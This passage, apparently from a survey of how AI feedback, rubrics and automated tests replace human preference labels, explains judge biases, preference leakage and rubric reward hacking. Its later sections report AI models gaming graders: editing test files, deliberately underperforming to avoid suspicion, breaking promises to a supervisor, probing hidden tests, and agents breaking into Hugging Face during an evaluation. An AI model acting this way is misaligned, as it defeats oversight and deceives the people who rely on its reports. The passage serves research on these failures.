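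The tests mostly use the kinds of shift that the methods can handle. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes training on one mixture of preferences, with a mixing coefficient of 0.1, and testing on others. Sahu and Wells report that their method beats earlier robust and ordinary methods on similar tests and on Anthropic's HH data. These results support robust training when the balance between known preferences changes, but they are much weaker evidence about a language absent from the data or a tool the model has never used.

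## Replacing or supplementing human labels

Human labels are noisy and expensive, and they go out of date as the policy and its users change. Developers therefore use language models, written criteria or programs for part of the judging. These substitutes remove some of these problems but introduce others.

### Language models as judges

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an LLM judge's choices replace the annotators' labels, and the rest of the training can stay the same. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) added written principles. The policy first used these to criticise and rewrite its own responses to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of new responses, and its choices became the harmlessness labels. People still supplied the helpfulness labels. Song also describes self-rewarding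 models, in which the policy judges its own responses during training.

Annotators often disagree because they use different criteria or thresholds. An LLM judge can reduce this noise by applying the same written principles to every pair. But an instruction such as "choose the less harmful response" still needs interpreting, so every label depends on one model's interpretation.

LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o matched the human choice in 67.7% of pairs on one benchmark of human preferences, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 67.3%. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other on about 73% of pairs, though on different data. In child safety, *CAREBench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 between human annotations and a weighted combination of three newer models, and 0.50 when the three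 were weighted equally.

Some judges favour whichever response comes first. Suppose a judge can identify the better response in 70% of pairs and picks the first one in the rest. If the developer randomises the order, half of those remaining picks are wrong, so 15% of all labels are wrong at random. If the developer instead runs the judge on each pair in both orders, the two verdicts conflict on exactly the 30% of pairs where the judge picks by position. The developer can then drop those pairs or call them ties, but this requires twice as many judgements. Swapping the order does not reveal a preference for longer responses, because a judge with that preference picks the same response in either order.

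### Judges that favour related models

A judge may also favour responses from its own model family. This bias is harder to measure because that family's responses may really be better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing how a model and a panel of outside judges rank the same medical answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the panel did, including models whose answers rarely came first. Hiding the models' names changed the bias by only about 8%.

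LLM judges' preference for their own outputs probably comes from style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, so the selections did not carry any model's writing style. When the judges did not know who had made a selection, they did not favour their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own still raised its score, even if the label was false. The size of the bias also depends on the task, and CAREBench found no strong tendency for judges to pass responses from their own model family.

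A judge can show the same bias toward answers it did not write if they come from a model trained on its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

The researchers' leakage score measures how much better a student model does when the judge is the model that wrote its training data. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, and 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the score is 20%.

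| The two judges, which also wrote the training data | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but they measured almost none between GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Their score only detects differences between two judges, so if GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 give higher ratings to the same style, both could overrate both students and the score would still be zero.

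For Mistral models trained on answers from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when closely related models replaced those two as judges, and to 2.8% when older models from the same companies did. It was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini supplied preference labels for DPO instead of writing the answers. Several experiments described earlier used the same model to label the training pairs and to judge the trained policy, so their win rates may be somewhat inflated, though probably by less than if that model had also written the responses.

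The judges did little or no better than guessing when asked to recognise their own students' responses. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written a response was right 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. In a later test, rewriting the responses to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

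To test remedies, Li and colleagues used pairs with human labels in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. They compared how often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's response with how often it wrongly chose the other one. The difference was 17.8 points. Special instructions and paraphrasing did not reduce it, but adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

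People can also correct the judge before training, and envelope sampling reduces the number of labels this takes. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate the reduction for a simplified case in which the judge overrates some rare bad responses and each label corrects the judge only on the labelled response. Suppose there are 100 such responses, which together make up 1% of the policy's output. By their formulas, about 1,500 labels on envelope samples give a 95% chance of correcting the judge on all 100. Even with 7,000 labels on ordinary samples, there is at least a 95% chance that enough errors remain for strong optimisation to exploit.

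### Joint curation by people and models

Liu and colleagues used people and LLM judges to clean up existing data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, many labelled by language models with little checking, from more than 40 public sources. After curation they kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on them with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The first stage produced about a million pairs over eight rounds.

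1. A language model describes each pair: the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, what the user probably wants, and how to judge this particular case.
2. Annotators check these descriptions and label a small set of pairs. They may search the web, run code or consult language models, but they have to make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and test it on the human-labelled set.
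4. For each human-labelled pair, they look for similar unlabelled ones. They retrieve up to eight if the reward model got the pair wrong, four if it gave the right answer with 60% confidence, and one at 90%.
5. Several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in the prompt, and the researchers combine their votes.

The second stage covers the remaining millions of pairs without new human labels. If the best reward model from the first stage agrees with a pair's original label, the pair needs no new label. Otherwise, LLM judges label it, again using human-labelled examples. A further filter keeps a pair only if its label agrees with another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, and with either the first reward model or the judges.

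The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The strongest 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised its average to 88.6, probably because many of the discarded labels were wrong.

The small model, however, scored below the 70-billion-parameter model on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. On questions with several correct answers, where a reward model should not strongly favour any one of them, the small model scored 48.7 and the larger model 86.2.

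Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method only in the first round, because the whole process took too long to repeat. Filtering by language models alone improved the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points compared with giving them no examples.

The annotators' information and tools mattered as much as their involvement. In a separate comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding the machine-written descriptions increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with search and other tools increased it to 3.2. The annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition, which alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore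 be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large to be explained that way.

These are the developers' own results, and high benchmark accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. The filters also miss any bias that the annotators and the models share, such as a preference for longer responses.

### Scoring against a rubric

A preference label records which response won but not why. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and an LLM judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

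reward = (weight of desired criteria met + weight of undesired criteria avoided) / total weight.

For example, a rubric for a question about a fever might give 5 points for recommending a doctor, 3 for naming three warning signs and 2 for not suggesting leftover antibiotics. A response that recommends a doctor, names only two signs and does not mention antibiotics scores 7 out of 10 points, or 0.7. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, but language models often write those used in training.

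In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with such rubrics. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three frontier models from different developers to check the verdicts. On individual criteria, these three models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

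With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had levelled off. For criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, the researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected the credit.

| Share of new credits that the whole panel rejected | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, early in training | 39% | 63% |
| Weak judge, late in training | 65% | 75% |
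| Strong judge, throughout training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

Most of the judges' errors were failures to read closely. The judges accepted two warning signs where the rubric asked for three, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same.

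Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way for developers who cannot afford a panel to decide when to stop training, using only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and measure how much less probable the same responses are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy rubrics it cannot see. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's scores did not indicate that this peak had occurred.

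A strong judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's response on 78.4% of prompts. On 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

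The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Criteria for including some content or format carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require accuracy or forbid something carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the policy's responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

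Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights, and they ran each configuration once. Language models also judged the final comparison, but LLM judges often rate long answers higher, so length bias would not explain why they rated the shorter ones higher here.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some rubric criteria at random at each training step, so that a fixed template no longer reliably earns a reward. This could discourage the policy from relying on a few easy criteria, but it cannot penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

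### Rewards from tests and known answers

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, not from a judge's opinion. The program always gives the same response the same reward. This eliminates annotator disagreement and bias toward long or flattering responses, and a label is wrong only if the answer key or a test is wrong. The method only works for tasks where a program can check the result.

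Tests cover only some of what a developer wants. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 60% chance of passing ten tests with randomly chosen inputs. If it passes, training rewards it as fully correct. Training also rewards a program that merely stores the expected outputs. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this kind of rule-gaming with the faults common under rubrics, such as sycophancy, wordiness and self-praise.

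Some models cheat on the tests used to grade them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Anthropic reported that one of its models obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

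### Models that work out what the grader wants

A model that edits test files may have learned only that trick, or it may have learned a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the general strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows their intentions.

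The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their grader.

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, set in a world where the grader prefers one coding style and someone else, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
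3. Both copies do the same programming tasks. If each copy tends to use the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model gives the grader's wishes more weight.

The documents describe what each party wants and never how a model behaves, so they contain no model behaviour to copy. They also have to contrast two parties' preferences, because in early trials that mentioned only one party, models generalised its preferences to everyone else.

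The team tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, except that the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

Højmark and colleagues then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of the model from each stage and tested them on 14 sets of programming tasks. The grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, while the influence of those three relative to one another changed little.

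Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish only by using that tool.

| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

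The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 2 early in the run and by about 68 late in it. The late model still kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a general loss of honesty does not fully explain the change. A task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern.

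In tasks about coding style, the grader's average influence rose after Redwood's two models had learned to edit tests, from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned more than how to edit tests.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They do not show how the released o3 behaves, and they cannot separate the effect of verifiable rewards from the effects of everything else in the run. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways. But if the finding holds more widely, adding better tests may not be enough, because a model that correctly predicts what the new tests reward will pass them too.

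Related behaviour has appeared outside such experiments. When METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model built exploits into its submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

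### Where people still decide

All four substitutes depend on human judgement, but at different points.

| Substitute | Data problem it reduces | Problem it brings | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judges with principles | Cost, and annotators' differing standards | One model's biases in every label | The principles, and whether the judge applies them well |
| Joint curation | Wrong labels in large datasets | Errors shared by people and models pass the filters | The labels that guide and test the models |
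| Rubrics | Labels that give no reasons | Faults that no criterion penalises | The criteria and weights, unless a model writes them |
| Verifiable rewards | Disagreement and random errors | Gaps in the tests, and models that aim at the grader | The tasks, the tests and the correct answers |

A single human decision has more influence in these methods than in ordinary preference data, where a careless label spoils only one pair. A badly written criterion affects every response to its prompt, and a badly written principle or a test file that the model can edit can affect the whole training run. A developer who saves money on labels therefore has good reason to spend some of it on checking these decisions, preferably by examining responses from a policy already trained with them.
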